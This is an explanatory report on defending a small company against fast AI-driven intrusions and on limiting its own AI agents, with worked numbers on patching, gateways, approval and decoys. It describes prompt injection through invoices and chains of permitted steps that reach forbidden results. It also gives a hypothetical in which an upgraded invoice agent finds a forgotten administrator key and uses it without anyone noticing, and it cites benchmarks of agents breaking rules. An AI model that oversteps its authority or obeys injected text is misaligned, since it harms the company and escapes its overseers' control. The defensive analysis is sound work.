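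Passkeys have two common weak points. If the clerk's old password still works, or anyone with access to her email can reset her login, an attacker will use that route instead. CISA therefore tells organisations to eliminate older login methods when they adopt phishing-resistant ones. The second comes after login, when the site gives the browser a temporary token so that the user doesn't have to sign in again on every page. An intruder who controls the laptop can steal the token or use the open session directly. A passkey would not have protected the administrator's session on Pellworth's directory, because he had already logged in.

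### Keys that programs use

Programs that log in to other programs can't use a fingerprint, so they usually hold a secret key, which somebody has to store. Martin quotes the NCSC's warning that a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years, "can be found in minutes".

Short-lived keys limit how long a leaked key can be used. The program proves its identity to an issuing service and receives a key that works for, say, an hour, instead of storing a permanent one. If a one-year key leaks at a random moment, it remains usable for six months on average, compared with 30 minutes for a one-hour key. The improvement is smaller against an agent already on the machine, which can ask for a new key whenever the old one expires, so the key's scope matters as much as its lifetime. If the key can only read the prices of plumbing parts, an agent that keeps renewing it can still read only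 those prices. The issuing service needs strong protection, because anyone who controls it can issue keys to everything.

For the contractor at Pellworth, the equivalent would be an account that works only on the web server and only on the day of the visit. He could still leave the password in a settings file, but it would no longer work by evening.

Secret scanning searches code for keys that people have left in it, by looking for text that matches a known key format or seems too random to be ordinary writing. Scanners should check every change before it enters the shared code. They should also search older versions, because a key deleted from the latest version remains in the history. Whoever finds a key should cancel it before removing it from the code, since someone may have copied it already. Scanners easily miss passwords made of ordinary words, and many don't check documents and chat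 messages, which an intruder's agent can read quickly.

Administrators should also have two accounts. Pellworth's administrator would use an ordinary account for email and web browsing, and a privileged account only on the separate machine for managing the directory. An intruder who took over his laptop could then open his email but not the company's accounts. The directory should block logins to the privileged account from any other machine, so that the protection does not depend on him remembering to keep the two accounts separate.

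### How a fix reveals the flaw

Every security update contains information about the flaw it removes. Suppose the makers of Pellworth's web shop add a line that checks whether the customer asking for an order is the one who placed it. Anyone who compares the old and new versions can see that the old one lacked this check, so customers could open each other's orders. An attacker still has to work out which request reaches that code, but now has to search only a few lines instead of the whole program. Even if the software maker doesn't describe the flaw, the people who install the update can still find the change.

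For decades, skilled people have compared software before and after a fix to find the flaw it corrects. This took them long enough that a company could often test the fix for two weeks and install it before anyone attacked. Systems like exploit_agent now do the comparison continuously, so companies have less time.

Greig describes a flaw that an AI research agent found in software from BeyondTrust, which sells remote-access products. The discovery gave BeyondTrust a chance to fix the flaw. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within seven. A customer that installed the fix after 14 days would have been vulnerable to all six groups, while one that installed it within 12 hours would probably have been safe.

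### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between a flaw becoming exploitable and the defender closing it. For a flaw that becomes exploitable only after the fix comes out, it can be calculated from two times, both measured from the release of the fix:

Exposure window = time to install − time to a working exploit

If the defender installs the fix first, the window is zero. The table compares a company that takes 14 days with one that takes 12 hours.

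| Time to install | Exploit appears after 10 days | Exploit appears after 6 hours | Attackers used the flaw for 30 days before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4 days | 13 days 18 hours | 44 days |
| 12 hours | none | 6 hours | 30 days 12 hours |

The slower company takes 14 days to patch a flaw, so it is exposed for four days if attackers need ten days to develop an exploit. If attackers need only six hours, the same patching schedule leaves it exposed for nearly 14 days. The faster company is then exposed for six hours, a window 55 times shorter.

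Six hours is a harsh assumption, because researchers needed about a day to write exploits for the PaperCut flaws. After PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October, many of the supposed exploits did not work, though attackers had working ones within a week (Kelly, 2026, *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*). Even so, a design that takes capability as given should allow for exploits that arrive sooner than they do now.

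The length of the window matters because attacks keep arriving. If attackers try Pellworth's web shop at random times, once every three days on average, there is a 99% chance of at least one attempt during the longer window and an 8% chance during the six-hour window. With four such flaws a year, even the company that patches faster has about a 28% chance of facing an attempt while one of them is open. Fast patching greatly reduces this risk, but keeping the service off the internet removes it.

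### What patching cannot do about zero-days

Installing fixes faster does little against zero-days, which attackers exploit before a fix exists, as the last column of the table shows. If attackers have used a flaw for 30 days before the fix comes out, installing it in 12 hours instead of 14 days shortens the total exposure by less than a third. The fix also does not remove an intruder who is already inside, so the company has to look for signs of a break-in.

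As Otto reports, Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with an average of eight per month in 2025. If zero-days turned up independently at the earlier 2026 rate of 11 per month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 400 months. They are not fully independent, because one group may use several flaws in the same campaign, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase. Better detection may account for part of it.

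Google's September analysis had put more weight on flaws with published fixes. According to Greig, Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, and attributed the increase to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws, not to "a flood of new zero-days". That explanation is hard to reconcile with the monthly zero-day figures. Eleven zero-days a month through July and 22 in August would make 99, or 70% of the 141, if Google counted both in the same way. It may have counted them differently, and it may have learned of some of the August cases after its September analysis. Until that is clear, a company should not assume that patching quickly would protect it from most of the flaws attackers use.

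Pellworth has to defend against the remaining flaws with controls that don't depend on knowing the flaw. Suppose its web shop contains a zero-day. Installing updates won't stop an intruder from using it to take over the web server. Segmentation, the limits on outgoing connections and the contractor's restricted account then determine whether the intruder gets anything else.

### What the agencies put first

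The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on 1 December with three priorities, which KBY Technologies lists in order. The first is the edge of the network, where the agency wants organisations to remove unnecessary internet access and patch what remains "within hours (rather than days)". They should also know what is exposed, watch it for suspicious activity, and be able to isolate and recover it. The second is old systems. If nobody can scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system, its owner should plan to replace or remove it, and meanwhile assume an intruder may already be inside. The third is everything else, including using passkeys wherever possible, adding a second login check where passkeys are not possible, and removing unsupported software.

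This order makes sense for agents that attack many organisations at once, because any of them can attack an exposed service, while only those already inside can exploit an internal flaw. But a company could spend a year securing its internet-facing systems and never get to the one account that gives access to everything. Pellworth should separate its directory administration early, because every known route in the attack graph passes through it.

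The NCSC thinks the newest models could "perhaps likely" compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed standard for basic security. But it does not treat the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation today.

On 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, had already published similar guidance on fixing weaknesses that intruders exploit at machine speed with frameworks such as ARTEX. CISA's list a month later overlaps heavily with the NCSC's. CISA adds that a company unable to patch promptly should consider removing the system or protecting it in some other way, and that every account and program should have only the permissions it needs.

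### When patches break things

Updates sometimes break working systems, and this will happen more often the less time a company spends testing. In August the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, warned the G20 in a letter that faster patching could itself create "operational and resilience challenges" if testing and recovery cannot adapt safely (quoted in Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*).

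The best-known failure of this kind was in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but its customers had to repair many of the machines by hand. The update changed how CrowdStrike's software detected attacks rather than fixing a flaw, but a hurried fix could fail in the same way.

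The volume of fixes makes the problem worse, because nobody can test them all carefully within hours. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that large software makers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in one month.

Most flaws do not need to be fixed so quickly. Greig cites a CISA count of more than 67,000 flaws published in 2026 by late September, and Google had counted 141 exploited flaws by the end of August. Attackers are therefore known to have exploited roughly 0.2%. The true share is higher because some attacks go undetected, but it is probably still small.

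A rough calculation shows when it is worth installing a fix quickly, without testing it. Suppose an untested update has a 2% chance of taking Pellworth's web shop down for a day, at a cost of $5,000, so that skipping the test costs $100 on average. Suppose also that a break-in through the shop would cost $20,000 and that every attempt on an unfixed shop succeeds. If attackers have an exploit after six hours, installing the fix after 12 hours instead of 14 days saves about $18,000. Hurrying is therefore worthwhile if the chance that attackers will exploit the flaw at all is above about 0.55%. The chance is lower than that for the average published flaw, but probably far higher for a serious flaw in popular shop software that anyone on the internet can reach. CISA similarly advises organisations to prioritise the highest-risk flaws.

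Companies can also make fast updates safer. In a staged rollout, Pellworth installs an update on five laptops, checks that they still work, and updates the other 75 a few hours later. It can update a copy of the web shop and place a test order there before updating the real one. These checks catch updates that fail immediately, but not those that slowly corrupt data.

If testing will take longer, Pellworth can temporarily isolate the vulnerable system. The exposure window closes once attackers can't reach the flaw, which may be well before anyone installs the fix. Taking the shop offline overnight loses a few orders from builders who shop late. A hospital or payment system may have no quiet hours and would need a second system to take over.

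Exposing fewer systems reduces the number of hurried updates as well as the number of ways in. If each of 12 internet-facing services needs four urgent fixes a year, the administrator has 48 fixes to install. With three services there are 12, and the administrator has time to test each one.

### What a company of eighty people can do

Pellworth's only administrator cannot patch everything by hand within hours. If a fix comes out at six on a Friday evening and a working exploit follows at midnight, the web shop will have been exposed to that exploit for 56 hours by the time he arrives at eight on Monday. Automatic updates would prevent most of that exposure. ThaiCERT reports that the NCSC recommends an "update by default" approach. For a small company, this is usually worthwhile even if an update occasionally breaks a laptop.

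Pellworth can also pay someone else to run its exposed systems. If it rents its web shop from a company that hosts thousands of shops, a specialist team can install each fix for every customer at once. But a break-in at the supplier may reach all of those customers, and attackers do target such suppliers, as in the ConnectWise case. Before signing, Pellworth should ask how long the supplier took to install its last few urgent fixes and whether its staff use passkeys.

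Several of the remaining jobs take an afternoon and require no new products. The administrator can take staff-only login pages off the internet, replace default passwords, disable the contractor's account and switch on automatic updates. Passkeys for email, remote access and administration may take a few weeks, mostly because people need help setting them up. The NI Cyber Security Centre lists much the same work among its five urgent steps. Those steps also include upgrading, replacing or carefully managing older technology, which will take the longest and cost the most.

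Pellworth will probably never have the three separate directories or specialist reviewers that Zero Energy had, but it has much less to protect and far fewer systems to track. One person can know every service a company of eighty puts on the internet, which is rarely possible in a large organisation.

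## Limiting what an organisation's own agents can do

Pellworth's own agents already have the network access and working credentials that an intruder would try to get. Patches and passkeys do little to protect against an agent that staff let in on purpose, so Pellworth has to limit what its agents can do inside the network. Those limits must still work when the supplier replaces the model.

### A forgotten key and a better model

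Suppose Pellworth has an agent that matches invoices with purchase orders and submits payments of up to $2,000 each. The invoices are on the company's shared drive, and the administrator gave the agent read access to the whole drive because that was quicker than choosing folders. One of the drive's 40,000 files, a note from an old server move, contains a forgotten but still valid administrator key to the directory.

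A valve maker changes its name, and the payment program rejects its invoice. Only an administrator can edit supplier records, so after two more tries the agent reports the problem to the finance manager. Then the company that provides the agent switches it to a stronger model, and nothing else changes. When the next invoice fails in the same way, the agent works out that an administrator account could correct the record, searches the drive for instructions, identifies the key in the old note and uses it. The payment goes out on time, and the finance manager does not notice that an agent meant to pay for plumbing parts has used a key that controls the whole company.

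A rough calculation shows how suddenly this can become likely when the model improves. Suppose that using the key takes six dependent steps, that 200 invoices a year get stuck, and that the agent looks for a way around the problem in one case out of 20. A model that succeeds at 50% of steps would complete all six about once in six years, while one that succeeds at 95% would do so about seven times a year. The permission was excessive from the start, and the years without trouble were due to the old model's limited ability.

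*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes an agent's authority from its competence (what it can infer or plan) and its affordances (the actions its harness makes possible). A model upgrade raises an agent's competence but should not change its authority. At Pellworth, the forgotten key let the agent use its competence to gain more authority.

### Authority on paper and within reach

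The administrator would describe the agent's authority very differently from someone who had traced everything it could get to.

| Authority in the written policy | Authority within reach |
|---|---|
| Read invoices | Read all 40,000 files, including the key |
| Submit payments of up to $2,000 | Submit any number of such payments |
| Look up supplier records | With the key, change those records and almost anything else |

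Pellworth can find the reachable authority by listing everything the agent's account can open, adding every credential stored there and everything those credentials open, and repeating until nothing new turns up. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also suggests identifying the "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. For the invoice agent, this is currently the loss of the directory.

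Cancelling the key fixes the known problem, but other files may also contain working credentials. If one file in 10,000 does, a drive of 40,000 files has about a 98% chance of containing at least one, while a folder of 600 invoices has about a 6% chance. Narrowing the agent's access therefore protects Pellworth from undiscovered credentials too.

Agents do not reliably choose the narrowest access themselves. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) cites tests in which models kept to the least authority a task needed in under 15% of requests, with no attacker involved. It attributes this to the design of the tools. Broad tools are easier to use because they require little or no input, while narrow ones often require the model to specify a folder or an account. *SNARE* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, found unauthorised extra actions in about one in five harmless tasks. The benchmark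 was designed to provoke such behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

### Why written instructions are not enough

Pellworth could tell the agent never to use a credential it finds, and such instructions do help. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Code took no unrequested actions when its prompt stated what it was authorised to do, but took them in 17.1% of runs when researchers removed that statement.

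Stated rules work less well when the agent can't reach its goal without breaking them. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 30 security tasks that were impossible to complete within the rules. In one, the agent had to read a restricted helpdesk ticket without changing any ticket's owner, but the only way to read it was to reassign it. Agents broke the rules in 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. Caldwell and colleagues consider these rates an upper bound because real tasks often have a permitted solution, though some, such as dealing with a stuck invoice, may not.

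A more capable model can also be better at following rules. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 percentage points higher than Sonnet 4.6 on the same tasks without restrictions, and its rate of staying within the rules was 35.6 points higher. But other models of very similar ability differed considerably in how well they followed the rules, so Pellworth cannot assume that an upgrade will improve its agent's behaviour.

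Enforcing limits outside the model gives much more consistent results than instructing the model to follow them. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites an experiment with a program that sits between agents and their tools. With only written instructions, 48.5% to 68.5% of tool calls were unauthorised. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt reduced this to between 4% and 37%. When the program hid all tools not on the list from the agent, the rate was zero. Security specialists from SANS and Amazon, quoted by Help Net Security, also say that the model itself never counts as a security control.

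### One payment, step by step

Suppose the agent proposes to pay Harrow Valves $1,840 for invoice 4471. In a sound design, the proposal must pass several controls before any money moves.

An agent needs its own identity. If it used a finance manager's account, it would have all the manager's rights, and nobody could tell its actions from the manager's. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic keys, listing it in a register and denying access to any agent that is not listed.

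The agent's permission covers one task and expires. When the finance manager starts the day's invoices, the system issues a credential that works only with the payment program and expires after, say, 15 minutes. OpenAI recommends keeping credentials out of the text the model receives. The harness can attach the credential to the request, so the model never has a credential it could reveal or use elsewhere.

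A separate program, the gateway, then compares the request with a policy and refuses anything the policy does not explicitly allow. A rule that only gives the agent permission to use the payment tool is too broad, because, as *ToolFence* (2026) points out, an agent with unrestricted use of such a tool can send money to anyone. Pellworth's rule should require an approved supplier, the bank account on record, a matching purchase order and an amount of no more than $2,000. The gateway has to check every request afresh, because attackers can exploit an old "allow" decision that the system has saved, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns.

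The gateway also has to block bad requests, not just report them. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) compared letting flagged actions proceed with blocking them. Blocking them cut the success rate of attacks from 48.3% to 10.8%.

The agent runs in a sandbox that contains the invoice folder and can connect only to the gateway and the model. Without this restriction, an agent that can run programs might bypass the policy by contacting the payment program directly. The forgotten key is also harmless to Pellworth in this case, because the sandbox prevents the agent from reading the note or connecting to the directory.

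A routine payment to Harrow Valves can now go through. If it were the first payment to a new bank account, the gateway would hold it for the finance manager's approval, since money sent to the wrong account is hard to recover. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) ties each approval to the exact bytes of the action and allows it to be used only once, so an agent cannot get approval for one payment and then change the account number. The designers should decide which actions need approval, because an agent with that power could exempt all of its own actions.

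Finally, the gateway records who started the task, which agent acted, what it requested, what the gateway decided and what happened. The agent has no permission to write to this log. The Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that a person should review any request to delete records before it is carried out.

These controls enforce only the rules that someone has written. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a gateway with a mathematically verified core, acknowledges that the gateway cannot enforce a requirement missing from the policy. If Pellworth forgets to require a matching purchase order, even a gateway that works perfectly will let its agents pay invoices for goods that nobody ordered.

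### Prompt injection

A model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into that material. An invoice might include a line stating that Harrow Valves has a new bank account and instructing the agent to send all payments there. The attacker needs only the address where Pellworth receives invoices, not access to its network.

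Agents need some of the instructions they read, so filtering out all of them would not work. Christodorescu and colleagues compare prompt injection to a program that loads new code while it runs, which is dangerous but often necessary. An agent has to follow a tool's documentation, for example, and should heed a note that an invoice replaces an earlier one. Software that tries to detect malicious instructions is unreliable. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) tested three such detectors and found that they missed many attacks and flagged harmless text.

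A safer rule is that text the agent reads may inform an action but never authorise one. If an invoice from Harrow Valves gives a new account number, the agent can report it, but the gateway still allows payment only to the account on record. Someone at Pellworth changes that record after phoning Harrow Valves on a number Pellworth already had. A more persuasive message or a more capable agent would not change which account the gateway accepts.

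A system can enforce the same rule through the order in which it makes decisions. In *ToolFence*, a separate model writes the rules for a task from the user's request and a reviewed list of tools, before the agent reads anything from outside. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes a design called CaMeL in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). CaMeL converts the user's request into a small program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so text in an email cannot silently change the program's commands.

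Pellworth can also separate the capabilities that make injection most dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. One agent could read suppliers' emails and fill in a form, and another could make payments from the form without seeing the emails. The form should accept only known supplier names, invoice numbers and amounts, because a free-text box would carry the attacker's instructions to the second agent.

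### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

An agent can follow every individual rule and still do something its owner prohibited. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. A check of that request alone would find nothing wrong, because the tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name.

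*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this "semantic privilege escalation". It becomes more dangerous as planning improves, because finding a useful combination of permitted steps is a planning problem. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites research in which sequences of individually harmless tool calls achieved a harmful result more than 90% of the time.

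The simplest remedy is to make some permissions depend on what the agent has already done. For instance, once an agent opens customer records, the gateway could block it from sending external email until the task ends. This requires no judgement about the email's content, but it will sometimes stop a legitimate message.

Tracking the flow of data is more precise. Hossain and colleagues built a system that records which files an agent used to make each new file, so the auditor's attachment stays linked to the raw rows however often the agent copies or renames it. The permitted totals also come from those rows, so the system has to check how the agent produced a file as well as where the data came from. In tests, it detected 89.2% of 120 points at which an agent was about to break the user's rules. For one agent, blocking those actions and any for which the evidence was incomplete reduced the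 share of harmful results from 43.3% to 5.0%.

Limiting the size of each payment isn't enough without a limit on the total. If Pellworth only capped each payment at $2,000, an agent could still spend $100,000 in 50 payments. If the company normally pays $10,000 a day, a daily cap of $15,000 would prevent most of that loss. The gateway should count payments across all of the company's agents and sessions, or an agent could get a new allowance by starting a new session. In *Agenra*, an attempt counts towards the limit even if its outcome is unknown, so failed calls don't give an agent extra tries.

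Some commitments would pass all of these tests. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to continue its work. The vendor and the amount may be acceptable, but the renewal is a new contract. Pellworth's purchase-order rule would stop the renewal because it defines the task as well as the size of the payment.

### Measured protection and lost usefulness

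The system that Shi and colleagues tested is meant to fit the policy to each task automatically. A language model writes rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A conventional program then checks whether each change would allow anything that the old rules did not. Restricting payments to Harrow Valves narrows the policy, so the change takes effect immediately. Adding permission to edit supplier records widens it and requires approval. In one set of tests, only 6% of the proposed changes widened the policy.

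Papers on other systems report similarly large reductions in attacks. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), for example, describes a system that blocked every privilege escalation attempt in its tests.

| Source and test | Attacks or harmful actions that succeeded without the control | With the control | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Tasks completed without an attack fell from 79.4% to 76.3% |
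| Shi and colleagues, ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | About the same |
| Jing, privileged actions | 98.3% | 7.7% | Wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions |
| Hossain and colleagues, multi-step tasks | 43.3% | 5.0% | Small loss |
| *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, privilege escalation | 99.5% | 0% | Better than under attack without the control |

The AgentDojo completion rates come from *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), which also reports that the policy raised completion during attacks from 54.0% to 61.3%. The tests used different attacks, so readers cannot use the table to rank the systems.

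Shi and colleagues measured the 1.0% rate with every request for wider permissions approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each request to widen them, no attack succeeded. The policy also helped agents built on other models, which is encouraging for a company that expects its model to change. With Claude Sonnet 4, which already resisted most of the attacks, the attacks' success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

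But a determined attacker may succeed more often than a low attack success rate on a benchmark suggests. On ASB, most of the remaining failures happened because the attacker's tool closely resembled a legitimate one and the policy allowed it. An attacker who finds such a gap can use it repeatedly until someone corrects the policy. The agents in these tests also mostly used models much weaker than those of late 2026, and the newer models might find more gaps.

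### Do tight limits make agents useless?

Companies buy agents because they can handle situations that nobody planned for, but a strict policy blocks the actions those situations require. Jing's results suggest how frustrating this could be. If a gateway refused 11.1% of legitimate actions, and each refusal were independent, only 31% of ten-action tasks would avoid a refusal.

How much a restriction reduces an agent's usefulness depends on what the agent can do after a refusal. *APPA* (2026) tested a system that restricts the flow of data but gives the agent ways to recover. Removing the system's plans for fixing a blocked step cut task completion to 35.0%, and removing the option of continuing in a separate branch cut it to 56.5%. No attacks succeeded in either case, so much of the system's usefulness came from the recovery features, but the measured security did not depend on them. A gateway's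 refusals should therefore include the reason and what would be allowed instead.

Limits can even improve an agent's work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that checking actions before they run can help agents complete more tasks, because some forbidden actions silently damage records and make the task impossible to finish. Pellworth would benefit in the same way if the gateway refused a duplicate payment.

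For narrow tasks, the objection is weak. If Pellworth's agent handled 1,000 invoices a month and its completion rate fell by 3.1 percentage points, as in the AgentDojo tests, staff would have 31 more invoices to process, which would take about five hours at ten minutes each. The objection is much stronger for an agent that does open-ended research or runs a company's servers, because nobody can list the necessary actions in advance. Such an agent can still have wide freedom inside a sandbox containing copies of the data, with strict checks only on what leaves it.

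Controls that obstruct legitimate work can also push staff towards less supervised tools, as OpenAI warns.

### Human approval at volume

Having a person approve every action may not remove the need for good rules, because people can approve harmful requests. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers each judged 12 agent requests, half of them harmful. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt allowed 55.0% of the harmful requests. Showing a full log of earlier steps and the user's original instructions reduced this to 32.5%. A screen that also linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect reduced it to 24.2%, but the study was too small to establish that this screen was better than the log.

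Decisions also took longer with the combined-effect screen, at a median of 33 seconds compared with 16 for the ordinary prompt. If Pellworth's agent sent the finance manager 200 requests a day, she would spend almost two hours reviewing them on that screen. If she made mistakes at the same rate as the volunteers, she would wrongly refuse about 28 legitimate requests a day and still approve about one in four harmful ones. She might do worse, because half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, while she might see one harmful request a month and stop looking for them.

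Approval is an even weaker safeguard when an agent can repeat a refused request. If a harmful request has a 24.2% chance of approval each time and the decisions are independent, it would be approved at least once in five tries about 75% of the time. The gateway should therefore treat a refusal as final for that task, even if the agent rewords the request.

Human approval works best when automatic rules have already settled the routine cases. If only 12 of 200 daily requests needed a decision, a finance manager could spend five minutes on each of the 12 and finish in an hour. The Frontier Model Forum similarly expects people to intervene mainly in consequential or uncertain cases.

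### What the guidance leaves open

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum all recommend most of this design, including minimal access, enforcement that does not depend on the model, and human approval for serious actions. They differ more on how much work to entrust to agents. The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that Britain's NCSC considers an agent unready for deployment if its owner cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. OpenAI, which sells agents, expects companies to expand an agent's access as they gather evidence that the limits work. The Frontier Model Forum says researchers still need to work out how to grant permissions only when a task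 needs them and revoke them immediately afterwards, without making recurring tasks impractical.

Paying invoices is arguably sensitive and not low-risk, so under a strict reading of the Five Eyes advice, Pellworth's agent would prepare payments and a person would send them. This would be sensible at first. Once the gateway, the sandbox and the daily cap are working, it seems reasonable to let the agent send small payments to known accounts, because the possible loss is limited.

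None of this guidance fully addresses the upgrade problem. The Five Eyes agencies recommend evaluating agents under changing conditions, including changes of model. OpenAI's closing checklist calls for a review when an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new execution environment, but does not mention a new model. It would not have prompted a review of the invoice agent, which learned to use the forgotten key without gaining any of those things.

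Zhang and Zhang propose a more complete rule. Each grant of authority should list the changes to the agent under which it stays valid, and any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent's permissions are the same. The grant also has a fixed ceiling that only a new decision by the user can raise. Good performance can restore or extend the agent's active permissions below that ceiling. They prove that no change to the agent can take its effects above the ceiling, provided that every relevant action goes through the gateway, and that the gateway correctly bounds the action's effects and stays outside the agent's control. Pellworth would have failed the first condition with the original access to the drive, because the key opened a route to the directory that bypassed the gateway.

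Pellworth could apply the rule by recording the model version in the agent's permissions. When the version changes, the agent would prepare payments but not send them until the administrator had again traced all the authority it could reach and the finance manager had checked a few days of its work. If the supplier changes the model without telling anyone, the agent will keep sending payments without these checks. Pellworth should therefore limit the agent's authority from the start to what it would accept for a far more capable agent.

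## Noticing, interrupting and recovering from a fast intrusion

Pellworth's closed routes, passkeys and limits on its own agents will stop many intrusions, but an unknown flaw or a forgotten account will eventually let one through. Pellworth then has to notice the intruder, cut it off before it reaches its goal, and repair any damage.

### What gives an intrusion away

An agent that has the contractor's password logs in to a laptop exactly as the contractor would, so Pellworth can't tell them apart by the login alone. According to The Hacker News, Italy's CSIRT advises defenders to judge activity by its origin, its pace, the amount of data it transfers and the sequence of actions.

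Pellworth could write a rule for each of these signs of intrusion. The contractor always connects from the same office, so a login from elsewhere is suspicious. Staff use two or three machines a day, so an account that tries 20 in ten minutes probably isn't a person. The web server sends out small order pages, so a single transfer of three gigabytes is worth investigating. It is also suspicious if someone logs in to the web server, lists the directory and then opens the administrator's laptop, because nobody's job requires that sequence.

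Rules about patterns also produce fewer false alarms than rules about single actions. Suppose Pellworth's 80 staff generate 50,000 logged actions a day. A rule that wrongly flags one action in 1,000 raises 50 false alerts a day, and the administrator will soon stop reading them. A rule that judges each person's whole day, and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of those days, raises about one false alert every 12 days. Each machine records only part of the sequence, so to apply such rules, Pellworth has to collect its logs in one place that an intruder can't alter.

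### The chance of at least one alert

If each step of an operation raises an alert with probability d, it goes unnoticed with probability 1 − d. If the steps are independent, all n of them go unnoticed with probability (1 − d)ⁿ, so:

Chance of at least one alert = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

When d, the chance that a single step raises an alert, is 5%, an operation of 32 steps has about an 81% chance of raising at least one alert, and an operation of eight steps has about a 34% chance. An agent that finds a shorter route is therefore less likely to raise an alert, and it is also more likely to complete the operation.

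Each failed attempt also gives defenders a chance to detect the intrusion. An agent that succeeds on 60% of its attempts needs about 53 attempts to complete 32 steps, which raises the chance of an alert to 93%. As models make fewer mistakes, defenders lose those extra chances.

The formula overestimates the chance of an alert if the whole monitoring system might be broken. Suppose Pellworth's monitoring is equally likely to work, with d at 10%, or to record nothing useful, with d at zero. The average d is still 5%, but the chance of an alert over 32 steps is 48% instead of 81%. The second case is realistic, since the commercial product missed everything AISI's agents did on the institute's own systems. Pellworth's administrator can test the monitoring by trying to log in to 20 machines and seeing whether an alert arrives.

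### A five-hour operation and an eight-hour queue

An alert helps only if someone contains the intruder before it reaches its goal. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy took a little over five hours. If Pellworth's alerts wait eight hours in a queue, even an alert on the intruder's first action gets attention about three hours too late.

The table assumes 32 steps of equal length, a 5% chance of an alert at each, and containment that always works once it happens.

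| Time from alert to containment | Chance of stopping a five-hour operation | Chance of stopping a one-hour operation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 80% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 72% | 0% |
| 3 hours | 46% | 0% |
| 8 hours | 0% | 0% |

Better sensors would not help Pellworth while it has an eight-hour queue. Cutting the delay to an hour would stop most five-hour operations with the sensors it already has. But a one-hour response fails completely once agents can finish in an hour, and some ARTEX intrusions have already reached privileged access in under three hours. A company that takes agents' capability as given should aim to respond within minutes. Pellworth's only administrator cannot do that at three in the morning, so the company needs either an outside monitoring service with permission to act or software that takes the first step automatically.

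### Decoys

Software can safely act on an alert only if that kind of alert is nearly always right, and alerts from decoys come close. A decoy is a fake account, file, key or machine that no employee has any reason to use, so any use of it suggests an intruder. *PHANTOM* (2026), which describes a system that generates fake credentials, points out that a stolen decoy key can still expose an intruder when the defender missed the original break-in.

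Decoys turn an agent's thoroughness against it. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a formula for an intruder who finds m real credentials and k decoys, cannot tell them apart and picks one at random. If the alarm fails to go off with probability β, then:

Chance of detection = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

With one real key, three decoys and a perfect alarm, an agent that picks one key at random has a 75% chance of setting off the alarm. An agent that tries every key it finds will use a decoy. The 75% figure doesn't hold if the agent can recognise the real key, for instance from a log showing that a program used it yesterday. *PHANTOM* also warns that scanning tools can pick out fakes whose names or patterns differ from the organisation's own, so Pellworth's decoys should look like its real accounts.

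The placement of decoys matters too. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a mock records service with a debugging page that leaked a real key, and put decoys elsewhere on the service. A small language model ignored every decoy, took the real key and exported the records in six requests. It did not need to explore further. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with an even smaller model, changing what the debugging page returned.

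| Debugging page | Agent exported the records | Defence cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 sessions | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Returns a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All of the prevention came from removing the leak. The decoy revealed that someone was attacking and who it was, which a missing page cannot do. The agent was told where the debugging page was, and its model was far weaker than those attackers use, so the 19 out of 20 result may not carry over to stronger agents.

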